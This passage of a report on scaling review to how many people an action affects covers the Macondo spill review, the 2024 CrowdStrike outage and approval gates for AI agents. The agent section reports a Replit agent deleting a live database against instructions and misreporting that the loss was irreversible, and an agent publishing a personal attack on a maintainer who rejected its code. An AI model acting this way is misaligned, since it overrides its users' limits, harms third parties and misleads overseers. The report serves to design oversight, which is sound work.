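However, MMS already had enough information to make a much larger estimate. In a 2000 assessment of deepwater drilling, it had found that stopping a blowout could take 60 to 120 days. At the rate Ixtoc leaked, a blowout that long would release between 600,000 and 3.6 million barrels. MMS had also recommended more research into deepwater blowouts, but decided that none of it was urgent enough to hold up drilling. The Council on Environmental Quality notes that researchers later published several studies on these questions, but that MMS did not incorporate them into its 2007 reviews.

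A larger forecast might have led to better preparation, though it would not have made the well safer, and NEPA would still have let MMS approve the plan. In 2000 MMS was considering a rule that would have required operators to show they had access to a rig for stopping a blowout. Macondo leaked about 56,000 barrels a day on average, so stopping it one day sooner would have prevented a leak 12 times the size of the largest spill MMS had modelled.

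A higher tier also gives outsiders more to challenge. In 2008 a federal appeals court found MMS's assessment of an Arctic exploration plan inadequate. MMS later withdrew its approval of the plan, and the court vacated its ruling because there was nothing left to decide. No court had reviewed the Gulf exclusion when Alexander wrote. The low tier removed the last scheduled opportunity to correct the poor spill estimate before drilling, though it did not cause the poor estimate.

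### What changed after the spill

In August 2010, the Council on Environmental Quality published seven recommendations for MMS's future reviews, but it did not try to judge whether the earlier ones had been adequate. It advised the agency to review deepwater wells individually, analyse unlikely but catastrophic spills, and reconsider the exclusions. It also wanted data and safety commitments to carry over from each review to the next, and it wanted Congress to remove the 30-day limit.

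The agency had already begun requiring companies to describe blowouts and worst-case spills in their plans. A 2008 notice had let BP omit some of this information. On the day the recommendations came out, the agency also stopped using exclusions for deepwater drilling similar to the Macondo operation, as the Department of the Interior's *Categorical Exclusions for Gulf Offshore Activity to be Limited While Interior Reviews* (2010) announced. MMS no longer existed by then, and the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) now conducts the environmental reviews that MMS used to do.

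A wider review of the exclusions stalled. BOEM's director ordered staff to stop using the exclusion for exploration and development plans in January 2017, in the last days of the Obama administration. Her successor reinstated it two months later but kept the 2010 restriction on deepwater drilling. The Center for Biological Diversity, which opposes new offshore drilling, found in BOEM's records that the agency had applied the exclusion to about 90 of 400 exploration plans and 560 of 600 development plans approved from 2018 to 2022.

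### The Seven County decision and later changes

In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* on how far beyond a project an agency has to look when it studies the project's effects. The case concerned a proposed 88-mile railway in Utah. The law firm Pillsbury explains that the railway could have led to more oil production nearby and more refining on the Gulf Coast. A lower court had overturned the railway's approval because the federal transport board had not studied those effects enough.

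The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 (SCOTUSblog, *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*). It held that agencies need not study the effects of other projects that are separate in time or place from the one they are approving. *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County* (Kranz and Perls, 2025) adds that this also applies to projects outside the agency's control. Courts must defer to an agency's choices about the scope and detail of a review if those choices fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness" (quoted in Linklaters, *SCOTUS Unanimously Limits Judicial Review and Narrows the Scope of NEPA Environmental*).

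Refining a well's oil would usually be a separate project, but a blowout is an effect of the well itself. The ruling therefore does not let an agency ignore blowouts, but it probably makes it harder to convince a court that the agency studied too small a spill.

The Council on Environmental Quality has since repealed its NEPA regulations, including one that required agencies to consider unlikely catastrophic effects if there was credible scientific evidence for them. The Department of the Interior's *National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026) kept categorical exclusions but removed three of the extraordinary circumstances, including "highly controversial" environmental effects. The department kept the circumstance most relevant to Macondo, highly uncertain and potentially significant effects.

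The first review in the Macondo chain may no longer take place. *Interior Skips NEPA Analysis For Offshore Drilling Expansion* (Stevenson, 2025) reports that BOEM proposed 34 lease sales for 2026 to 2031 without a NEPA analysis of the programme, calling the analysis "discretionary". Every such programme since 1980 had referred to one. BOEM does have a broad impact statement for the Gulf from 2025. According to the Federal Register's *Gulf of America, Outer Continental Shelf, Record of Decision To Reaffirm Decisions* (2026), BOEM plans to rely on that statement when it reviews individual sites and may also use it when checking for extraordinary circumstances.

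BP's latest deepwater plans show how the process works now. In January 2026, the company applied to drill an exploratory well under 6,981 feet of water. The 30-day limit still applies, but the Bureau of Ocean Energy Management (BOEM) did not treat the plan as formally submitted until 3 June. It finished its review 15 days later. This well got an assessment instead of an exclusion, and BOEM drew on a separate report about catastrophic spills. BOEM's *Site-Specific Environmental Assessment of Exploration Plan No. N-10267* (2026) found "no new significant impacts" beyond those in the 2025 impact statement. If that statement underestimates a danger, the same mistake could still affect the reviews of many wells.

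## The CrowdStrike update of July 2024: known reach, unforeseen harm

On 19 July 2024 a configuration file from the US security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed operations, and some emergency phone lines stopped working. As with the Macondo well, the level of checking depended on a category, and this file was in the one that got less checking. But CrowdStrike knew far more about reach than the forecasters in the earlier cases, because the file went only to computers running its software.

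### Two kinds of update

CrowdStrike's product, Falcon, monitors computers for signs of an attack. Customers install a program called a sensor on each machine. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes the two ways the company updates the sensor.

The first kind, Sensor Content, includes the program's code. CrowdStrike runs automated and manual tests on it, then releases it to the company's own computers, then to customers who volunteered to be early adopters, and finally to everyone else. Customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind.

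The second kind, Rapid Response Content, specifies which patterns of behaviour the sensor looks for. Before the outage, a program called the Content Validator checked each new file, and CrowdStrike then sent it to all customers at once. Customers could not delay these files, even if they kept the sensor itself a version behind. Adam Meyers, a senior vice president at CrowdStrike, told a congressional hearing that the company released 10 to 12 such updates a day. He said CrowdStrike had not treated them as code because they were "strictly configuration information" (House Committee on Homeland Security, *An Outage Strikes*, hearing transcript, 2025).

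There was a good reason to give data files a lighter release process than code, since attackers change their methods quickly and a detection rule is less useful if it arrives late. But the distinction between code and data was a poor guide to risk, because a data file can trigger an unnoticed bug in the program that reads it.

### Twenty-one fields, twenty values

In February 2024, CrowdStrike added a new type of detection rule to version 7.11 of its sensor to catch attacks that misuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. A definitions file specified 21 input fields for these rules, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how the mismatch got through the tests.

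For each field, a rule contains either a pattern to match or a wildcard, which accepts anything. If a rule had a wildcard in the 21st field, the sensor did not have to inspect that value, so its absence did no harm. All 12 automated test cases had a wildcard in that field. So did the first four rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers, in March and April, and they worked as expected.

On 19 July CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which had a real pattern in field 21. The Content Validator passed that rule because it, too, was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values. When the sensor tried to read the 21st value, it read the memory just past the end of its list of 20, an error known as an out-of-bounds read. It then used the contents as the address of a piece of text, but the address was invalid. Because part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system,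 the error crashed the whole computer, whereas in an ordinary application it would have crashed only that application.

CrowdStrike released the file at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it at 05:27. An average of about 109,000 machines a minute received it during those 78 minutes. The file did not affect Macs, Linux machines, or Windows machines that were offline the whole time.

Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that had already crashed. At first, someone had to fix each one by hand, which could take days in places with few technicians. CrowdStrike introduced automated repairs on 22 July, and a week later about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were online again.

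### Far beyond the machines' owners

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) puts the number of affected Windows machines at 8.5 million, less than 1 percent of the total. Many of them belonged to organisations that run critical services. Most people who depended on those services had never chosen CrowdStrike, and many had probably never heard of it.

Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights. The number of passengers affected took time to establish, although it should be one of the easier counts because an airline has a booking for every passenger. Six days after the outage, Fortune (2024) reported a US government estimate of half a million. Stempel's *Delta can sue CrowdStrike over computer outage that caused 7,000 canceled flights* (2025) gave a figure of 1.4 million, and Reuters' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown sparked by CrowdStrike*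 (2026) gave 1.3 million.

Disruptions at hospitals were harder to count. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (2025), Tully, Rao and colleagues used data from a project that was already scanning hospitals' internet services to detect ransomware attacks. They found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 US hospitals, or 34 percent. They classed 239 of the 1,098 services that went down as directly relevant to patients, including systems for viewing scans and monitoring unborn babies. More than half of the services were either irrelevant to care or impossible to identify.

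These figures show which systems stopped responding, not how many patients came to harm. Staff may have found ways to keep working, and the sample included only hospitals that used one brand of medical records software. Tully and colleagues knew of no organisation in the US that could monitor such failures nationally as they happened.

Reuters' *England’s health bookings system down but emergency services working, NHS says* reported disruption at most family doctors' practices in England. Gulf News reported that emergency operators in New Hampshire could see calls coming in but could not answer them.

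### What CrowdStrike could have known

CrowdStrike could have put a fairly tight upper limit on the number of machines at risk without forecasting how many people would share anything. It tracks how many sensors connect, and the number normally varies by only about 1 percent from week to week. It also knew that its customers included 298 of the 500 largest US companies and 43 of the 50 states.

But knowing the reach did little to help CrowdStrike decide which updates to check. Most of the 10 to 12 daily updates presumably went to millions of machines, so ranking them by reach would have put them close together at the top. They differed in the other terms of the gate rule, the chance of a fault (p) and the harm it would do to each person (h), and CrowdStrike misjudged both.

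CrowdStrike wrote in its review that it trusted the July file because of the tests in March, the Content Validator and the four earlier successes. Four successes are weak evidence, since a type of rule that failed half the time would still succeed four times in a row with a probability of 1 in 16. These four were even weaker evidence because none of the rules used the field that caused the crash.

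CrowdStrike's longer record was much better. Meyers said that its processes had worked for a decade without such an incident. If the company sent 11 updates a day throughout, that is one failure in about 40,000 updates. The insurance company Parametrix estimated the losses from that failure at $5.4 billion, which makes the expected loss about $135,000 per update. A rate based on one failure is unreliable, but even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, it would have been worth spending a few hundred dollars to test each file on a handful of computers.

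Delta argues in its lawsuit against CrowdStrike that a test on a single computer would have exposed the error. CrowdStrike's own account supports this. Computers crashed the next time Windows notified the sensor of the relevant kind of activity, and one of the company's remedies was to test every new rule instead of only the first of each type. Delta and CrowdStrike have sued each other, and both claims were still pending in June 2026, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

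The harm per machine depended on factors CrowdStrike could not easily see. United Airlines cancelled about 1,500 flights after the update, roughly a fifth as many as Delta, partly because it recovered faster. A good forecast of harm would therefore have had to account for how well CrowdStrike's customers could cope without their computers.

CrowdStrike also had less reason to worry about the harm than its customers' customers did. Delta puts its own cost at about $500 million, while CrowdStrike's lawyer expects any damages to be in the "single-digit millions of dollars", less than 2 percent of Delta's figure. A company that decides how much to check by what it might have to pay will check too little, so the h in the gate rule has to be the harm to everyone.

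### Releasing to a few machines first

After the outage, CrowdStrike began releasing Rapid Response Content in stages. A new file goes first to the company's own machines, then to early adopters, then to general customers. At each stage, CrowdStrike watches for crashes or other problems before widening the release, and it can withdraw the file if it finds any. Customers can also choose to receive updates later or not at all.

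Staged release partly replaces forecasting, because the developer can measure p and h on a small group of machines instead of estimating them in advance. Like the forecasts for Facebook photos, it relies on learning from the first exposures, but the developer withholds the release from everyone else in the meantime. If CrowdStrike had sent the July file to 1,000 machines and waited an hour, the file would probably have crashed about 1,000 machines instead of 8.5 million.

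How large the first group has to be depends on how common the fault is. If a fault hits a share f of machines at random, the chance that it appears at least once among n machines is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For rare faults, this reaches 95 percent when n is about 3/f.

| Share of machines that the fault hits | Machines needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Machines hit in a full release to 8.5 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
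| All | 1 | 8.5 million |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | 85,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 850 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 3 million | 8 or 9 |

The more machines a fault would affect, the easier it is to find in a small first group, so the faults that go undetected there tend to affect few machines. For any of the rare faults in the table, a group of the listed size contains only about three failures on average. Staged release therefore finds widespread faults with little harm, even if the developer doesn't know which updates contain them.

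Real monitoring needs larger groups than this, because computers also crash for other reasons. Suppose 1 in 1,000 machines crashes on an ordinary day. A group of 30,000 would then have about 30 crashes anyway, give or take five or six, and three more would not stand out. The group would need about 900,000 machines for the extra crashes to rise three standard deviations above the normal number. Crash reports that identify the cause reduce this problem. In July 2024, Microsoft's standard analysis tool identified CrowdStrike's driver as the cause of the crash, so engineers could have counted those crashes separately. The monitoring also has to treat missing reports as a warning, since a crashed machine may be unable to send one.

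The formula also assumes that the first group is a random sample. If a fault affects only computers with a certain brand of hospital scanner and the first group has none, adding more office laptops will not reveal it. *Safe Software Deployment*, a guide from US and Australian security agencies (CISA, FBI and ACSC, 2024), advises developers to consider the variety of devices as well as their number. Variety in the first group conflicts with protecting the most important machines. Meyers recommended the early group for test systems and said customers could hold critical ones back, which limits the damage but makes the first group less like the rest.

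Staged release was not new in 2024. After a faulty update crashed computers in 2007, the security company Symantec began releasing updates incrementally and built a way to restore machines automatically, as a member of Congress pointed out at the hearing. CrowdStrike already used staged release for its sensor software. According to its *One Year Later* (2025), by July 2025 it had also added a feature that detects repeated crashes and switches the machine to a safe mode, which should reduce the harm from a fault that gets past the first group.

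### Faults that a first group will not reveal

The original mismatch was in version 7.11 of the sensor, which CrowdStrike had released through its stricter process. The fault had no effect on customers' machines for almost five months because no rule used the 21st field. A staged release can reveal a fault only if something triggers it while the developer is monitoring the release.

Many errors in AI outputs are slow to cause harm or hard to notice. A crashed computer is obvious, but someone who reads a wrong answer about refund rights may never find out that they lost €5. If an error affects 1 in 10,000 readers and only 1 in 100 of those notices and reports it, a developer needs about 3 million readers for a 95 percent chance of receiving at least one report. Some harms, such as those from a poor choice of pension, may take decades to appear. To catch such errors, the developer has to have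 someone check the answers given to the first group of users instead of waiting for complaints.

Staging an urgent update leaves the people who wait without protection. The security agencies warn that attackers can study a published fix to find the weakness it repairs, then attack machines that do not have the fix yet. Suppose a six-hour delay leads to break-ins at 2 in every million machines, or 17 out of 8.5 million. If 1 update in 40,000 would crash all 8.5 million, immediate release causes an expected 212 crashes per update. Staging is then better only if a break-in does less than about 12 times as much harm as a crash. During a fast-moving attack, waiting six hours could easily do more harm than immediate release, so a developer might shorten the wait to a few minutes, which would still have caught the July fault.

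Staging is also less useful when nobody can undo the damage. It limits how many people an irreversible error harms, but it doesn't reduce the harm to those in the first group. This may be acceptable when a crash loses people a morning's work, but not when they get the wrong dose of a medicine. Some actions can't be staged at all. If an AI system deletes a database that a million people rely on, it affects all of them at once.

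Finally, a developer cannot limit a release to 1,000 people if those people pass it on. In the branching process described earlier, 1,000 initial sharers can easily become 10,000 or more. Withdrawing the original does not remove the copies, and this would also have been true of the AI-written skill file with the invented package name. CrowdStrike's file did not spread this way, because customers' computers received it from the company and did not pass it on.

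## AI agents' tool calls: deciding which actions need approval

CrowdStrike could put a limit on how many machines its update would reach because it controlled where the file went. Developers of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools, can sometimes do the same. To send an email, the agent's model produces a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and supplies its inputs, such as the address and the text. A separate program then carries out the call. An approval gate holds the call until a person or another program approves it.

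The operator of an approval gate can see the exact action and its target before anything happens, while a chatbot's developer knows much less about a paragraph that a user may or may not publish. Whether the operator can tell from that information how many people an action will affect depends on the kind of action.

### A million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the service through which other companies build on Claude. Claude scored each call for risk, from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (possible substantial harm). The researchers then grouped similar calls and averaged the scores in each group.

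About 80 percent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A human appeared to be involved in some way in 73 percent of calls. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the 0.8 percent figure is right, requiring approval only for irreversible actions would hold about 8,000 of every million calls for review. At one minute per call, one person could review them in about 133 hours.

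These figures have serious limits. Claude judged each call separately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to link calls into longer tasks, so a reminder sent to one customer looks equally harmless whether it is the agent's first that day or its three-thousandth. Claude also sometimes saw human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with human involvement is probably below 73 percent. It could not tell real actions from tests, which probably account for many of the riskiest calls.

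The risk score doesn't show how many people an action could affect either. Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 4.8, while deploying fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. Both scores may be reasonable, but an accident with the sodium might hurt a handful of people, whereas a faulty fix could affect everyone who uses the application.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a 0-to-10 harm scale. Its example of a 7 is deleting rows from a live database, but it doesn't specify how many rows or whose they are. No AI developer appears to publish forecasts of how many people an agent's individual actions will affect.

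### Sorting actions by stakes and reversibility

Current guidance mostly sorts actions into tiers. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* describes three. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead without approval. Medium-risk actions also go ahead, but the operator is told about them. High-risk or irreversible actions wait for a person's approval. A companion page, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, suggests starting by letting agents read data freely, having one reviewer approve low-risk changes, and applying stricter approval to payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

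These categories are easy to apply, but they can group together actions with very different effects, as the one that covered the Macondo well did. For example, deleting one duplicate contact and deleting a company's whole customer list both count as deletions.

Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, adds a fourth tier for actions that an agent should never take alone, which either need several people's authorisation or are forbidden. An action's tier depends on its stakes and how hard it is to undo. Bahidika lists the "number of third parties affected" as one possible measure of stakes, alongside the money at risk and exposure to regulation, but leaves the thresholds to whoever deploys the agent.

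Bahidika tried the scheme on 177 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI:

| Tier | Incidents |
| --- | --- |
| Automatic | 121 |
| Notify | 9 |
| Approve | 6 |
| Forbid | 41 |

This pilot assigned tiers partly from the harm that had already occurred, so it doesn't test whether anyone could have chosen the right tier in advance. Every incident with actual tangible harm went into the "forbid" tier. An agent's deletion of a database could land in the lowest tier or the highest, depending on whether someone restored the database from a backup.

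The paper is also inconsistent about the 41 harmful incidents. Its scoring table puts all of them in the "forbid" tier, but the text says that 15 of them, which involved systems with little autonomy, would only have triggered a notification. The paper concludes that the scheme would most plausibly have prevented or reduced the harm in the other 26, but this assumes that someone would have recognised the danger beforehand.

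### Which audiences can be counted

For some actions, the approval gate can count the people who would be affected instead of guessing. Suppose a travel company uses an AI agent for office work and software maintenance.

An agent tries to delete customer accounts that nobody has used for three years. Before allowing this, the approval gate counts the matching database records and finds 12,400. Some customers have two accounts, so it also counts the different email addresses and finds 11,900, which is close to the true number of people. This takes seconds. But the count can be too low when one record affects many people. If the agent changes the single record that holds the booking fee, every customer pays the new fee.

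Suppose an agent addresses an email to two colleagues and a mailing list. The tool call that the gate checks contains three addresses, but the list has 4,000 members, so the email will go to 4,002 people if the two colleagues aren't on it. If each person who gets it forwards it to 0.05 others on average, the branching formula gives a total of about 4,213, only 5 percent more.

An agent wants to change a public package that converts dates between time zones, and 2,000 public projects depend on it. If 1,999 of them have 50 users each and the other is a banking app with 3 million, about 3.1 million people depend on the package, nearly all through the banking app. The reviewer has to look up the largest projects as well as count them all. The list of dependent projects will omit private ones and include some that will never install the new version. The count is useful for spotting a widely used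 package, but it is a rough guide to the number of people affected.

Suppose an agent is about to post a complaint about an airline from an account with 300 followers. If 1 such post in 10,000 reaches a million people and the rest reach only the followers, the average reach is about 400. But a post's reach has no fixed upper limit, and the Twitter studies found that it is hard to tell beforehand which rare post will spread.

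An approval gate could act directly on the first two numbers. For the email, the main uncertainty is whether the message is wrong and how much harm an error would do. For the post, the number of people affected is also uncertain.

The approval gate should count the affected records or recipients itself, which needs only ordinary software, instead of asking the agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists misjudging an action's "blast radius", meaning how far its effects extend, among the main reasons agents do dangerous things. For example, an agent may treat a shared resource as if it were only for testing. AWS also warns against relying on a language model to classify risk if the model has read the same untrusted material that the request is based on, because that material could be used to manipulate it.

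### A deleted database and a hostile blog post

In July 2025, an AI coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes. Jason Lemkin, the founder of a community for software businesses, was testing the agent at the time. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* gives more precise figures, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, but takes them from the agent's own account.

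That account was not always reliable. The agent told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he recovered it manually. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), an incident record with AI-generated text, still describes the loss as permanent. This matters for tiers based on reversibility because an agent can judge an action irreversible when it can be undone.

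A gate could easily have counted these records, but with a threshold of 10,000 people it would still have allowed the deletion. The number of records also doesn't show how many of the executives were harmed. A rule that blocked every change to the live database would have worked without any estimate of reach. Lemkin had told the agent not to make such changes, but it still had the access it needed to make them. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the company was introducing automatic separation of development databases from live ones, better ways to restore data, and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

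Reach was much harder to predict in a case from February 2026. An AI agent proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*. Willison's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) describes how the agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice.

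Shambaugh wrote about the episode on his blog, The Shamblog, and the story spread through the press. His post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* recounts that one news site attributed invented quotations to him and later took the article down. The Wall Street Journal also covered the case, under a headline about bots bullying humans that Gizmodo's *It's probably a bit much to say this AI agent cyberbullied* criticized as overblown. Most people who heard about the agent's post probably learned of it through this coverage. The coverage depended on how Shambaugh and several editors responded, so a forecast based on the agent's existing readers would have missed it.

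However, the post could do harm even with a small audience, because it named one person and attacked his character in public. A rule requiring approval for any post that criticises a named individual would have caught it, regardless of how many people were going to read it.

The agent's anonymous operator later came forward and called the project a "social experiment". According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the agent ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. Such isolation can protect the operator's files and passwords, but not other people if the agent can publish on the internet.

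Neither case can show how common such incidents are. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, lists 44 incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scores how far each agent overstepped and how much it deceived people, but not how many people it affected.

### When small actions add up

As with federal rules, a threshold applied to each action separately can miss a large combined effect. Suppose the travel company's agent misreads a currency and emails 3,000 customers separately, asking each for the wrong amount. A gate that holds only emails with more than 100 recipients would let all 3,000 through.

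One solution is an action budget, which pauses the agent after a set number of actions, or a set amount of time or money, until someone renews its permission. With a budget of 200 emails, the first check would come after 200 customers had received the wrong amount. Bahidika also proposes keeping running totals, including one for reach, and moving the next action to a higher tier when a total passes its limit, but does not test this. The totals would also have to cover every session and every copy of the agent, since 30 copies that each write to 100 customers reach as many people as one copy that writes to 3,000.

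Adding up recipients doesn't help when the danger comes from how the steps fit together. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent copied the raw invoices into the file several steps earlier. There is only one recipient, and the reviewer can see the problem only by knowing where the file's contents came from.

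### What happens when people approve everything

An approval gate is useful only if the reviewer pays attention. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission prompts but reject 39 percent of the plans it presents for approval, which suggests they look at the plans more closely. The high approval rate for permission prompts doesn't prove that users are careless, since most prompts are probably for safe commands.

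Anthropic measured how much attention people pay to permission prompts in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it only 13.6 percent of the time. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. An automated check called auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

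The testers caught only six commands that the automated check missed, so requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone. Real users may be more careful than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic was also testing its own product. Still, the gap between the testers and the automated check is so large that these problems probably don't explain all of it.

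Smaller studies found similar results. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) surveyed 16 participants before its experiment. Only 3 said they read prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Some reports involved both problems.

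In the gate rule, inattention lowers q, the chance that a review catches a fault. If the specialist in the refund example caught 5 percent of errors instead of 80, a review would break even at 8,000 customers instead of 500. Sending more actions to review can therefore make each review less useful. Even a rough measure of reach is useful because it can keep trivial actions away from reviewers, leaving them more attention for the rest.

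Better approval prompts also help. Many show only a raw command, and most people can't infer much about its effects from that. Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers decide whether to approve an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55 percent of the unsafe requests. When the prompt also showed the user's original instructions and the combined effect of the earlier steps, they approved 24 percent.

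Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts. A plain log with the same information brought the figure down to 32.5 percent, and the remaining difference could be chance. The fuller prompt raised the typical decision time from 16 to 33 seconds, and participants approved slightly fewer of the safe requests. A line such as "This email will go to 4,002 people" would be quick to add and much easier to understand than a mailing list's address.

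People can also watch an agent work and interrupt it. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approved everything automatically in more than 40 percent of sessions, about twice the rate for newer users, but also interrupted the agent more often. Interrupting can work well for a long coding task, where the user has time to notice a mistake and can usually undo it, but it can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

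### Limiting what an agent can touch

A developer can also restrict what the agent is able to do, instead of predicting what it will do. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files and edit those in a chosen folder but has no network access. It needs approval for anything outside these limits. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI shows how much work the limits do:

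| What happened | Actions |
| --- | --- |
| Stayed inside the sandbox | 9,280 |
| Went to review and received approval | 713 |
| Went to review and were denied | 7 |

The reviewer, a second AI agent, had to examine only about 7 percent of the actions because the sandbox had already handled the rest. Nobody had to forecast how many people each action would affect. OpenAI's documentation for this feature, *Auto-review*, advises users who get too many routine requests to adjust the limits first.

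Limits on email can work similarly. Suppose an agent sends 10,000 emails a month. Twenty are legitimate newsletters to large lists, one goes to a list of 100,000 people by mistake, and the others have five recipients each. If the gate holds every email with more than 50 recipients, a reviewer sees 21 emails, including the mistaken one, and has a good chance of spotting it because there are so few.

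This kind of cap works by counting recipients and requires no forecast. It limits how many people the agent can write to directly, even if the developer has badly misjudged how often the agent makes mistakes. It doesn't limit the harm to each person, so it wouldn't stop the agent from sending a single patient the wrong dose.

Restrictions can also make an open-ended audience small enough to count. If the agent can post only to an internal page with 300 readers, the company knows roughly how many people will see a mistake. If the agent can change a package only in a private copy, no outside project receives the change until someone publishes it. The company can then use a staged release, as CrowdStrike now does.

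Anthropic describes a case in which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt. The check now distinguishes between public, private and trusted destinations for code, which separates limited audiences from unlimited ones but doesn't estimate the number of people in them.

Limits fail if users remove them. By June 2026, about 48 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had set rules that in practice let it run almost any command without asking. Limits can also be too loose for the task. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within the permitted workspace but did more there than they were asked to. A reviewer who checks only attempts to leave a sandbox will miss these actions.

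Some agents need a large audience to be useful. A newspaper's agent that posts headlines can't do its job if it is allowed to reach only 50 people. The newspaper's editors can read every headline before publication, or only some of them. If they read only some, the account's past audience gives a rough idea of how many people a mistake would reach, but the editors also need to judge which headlines could do serious harm if wrong.
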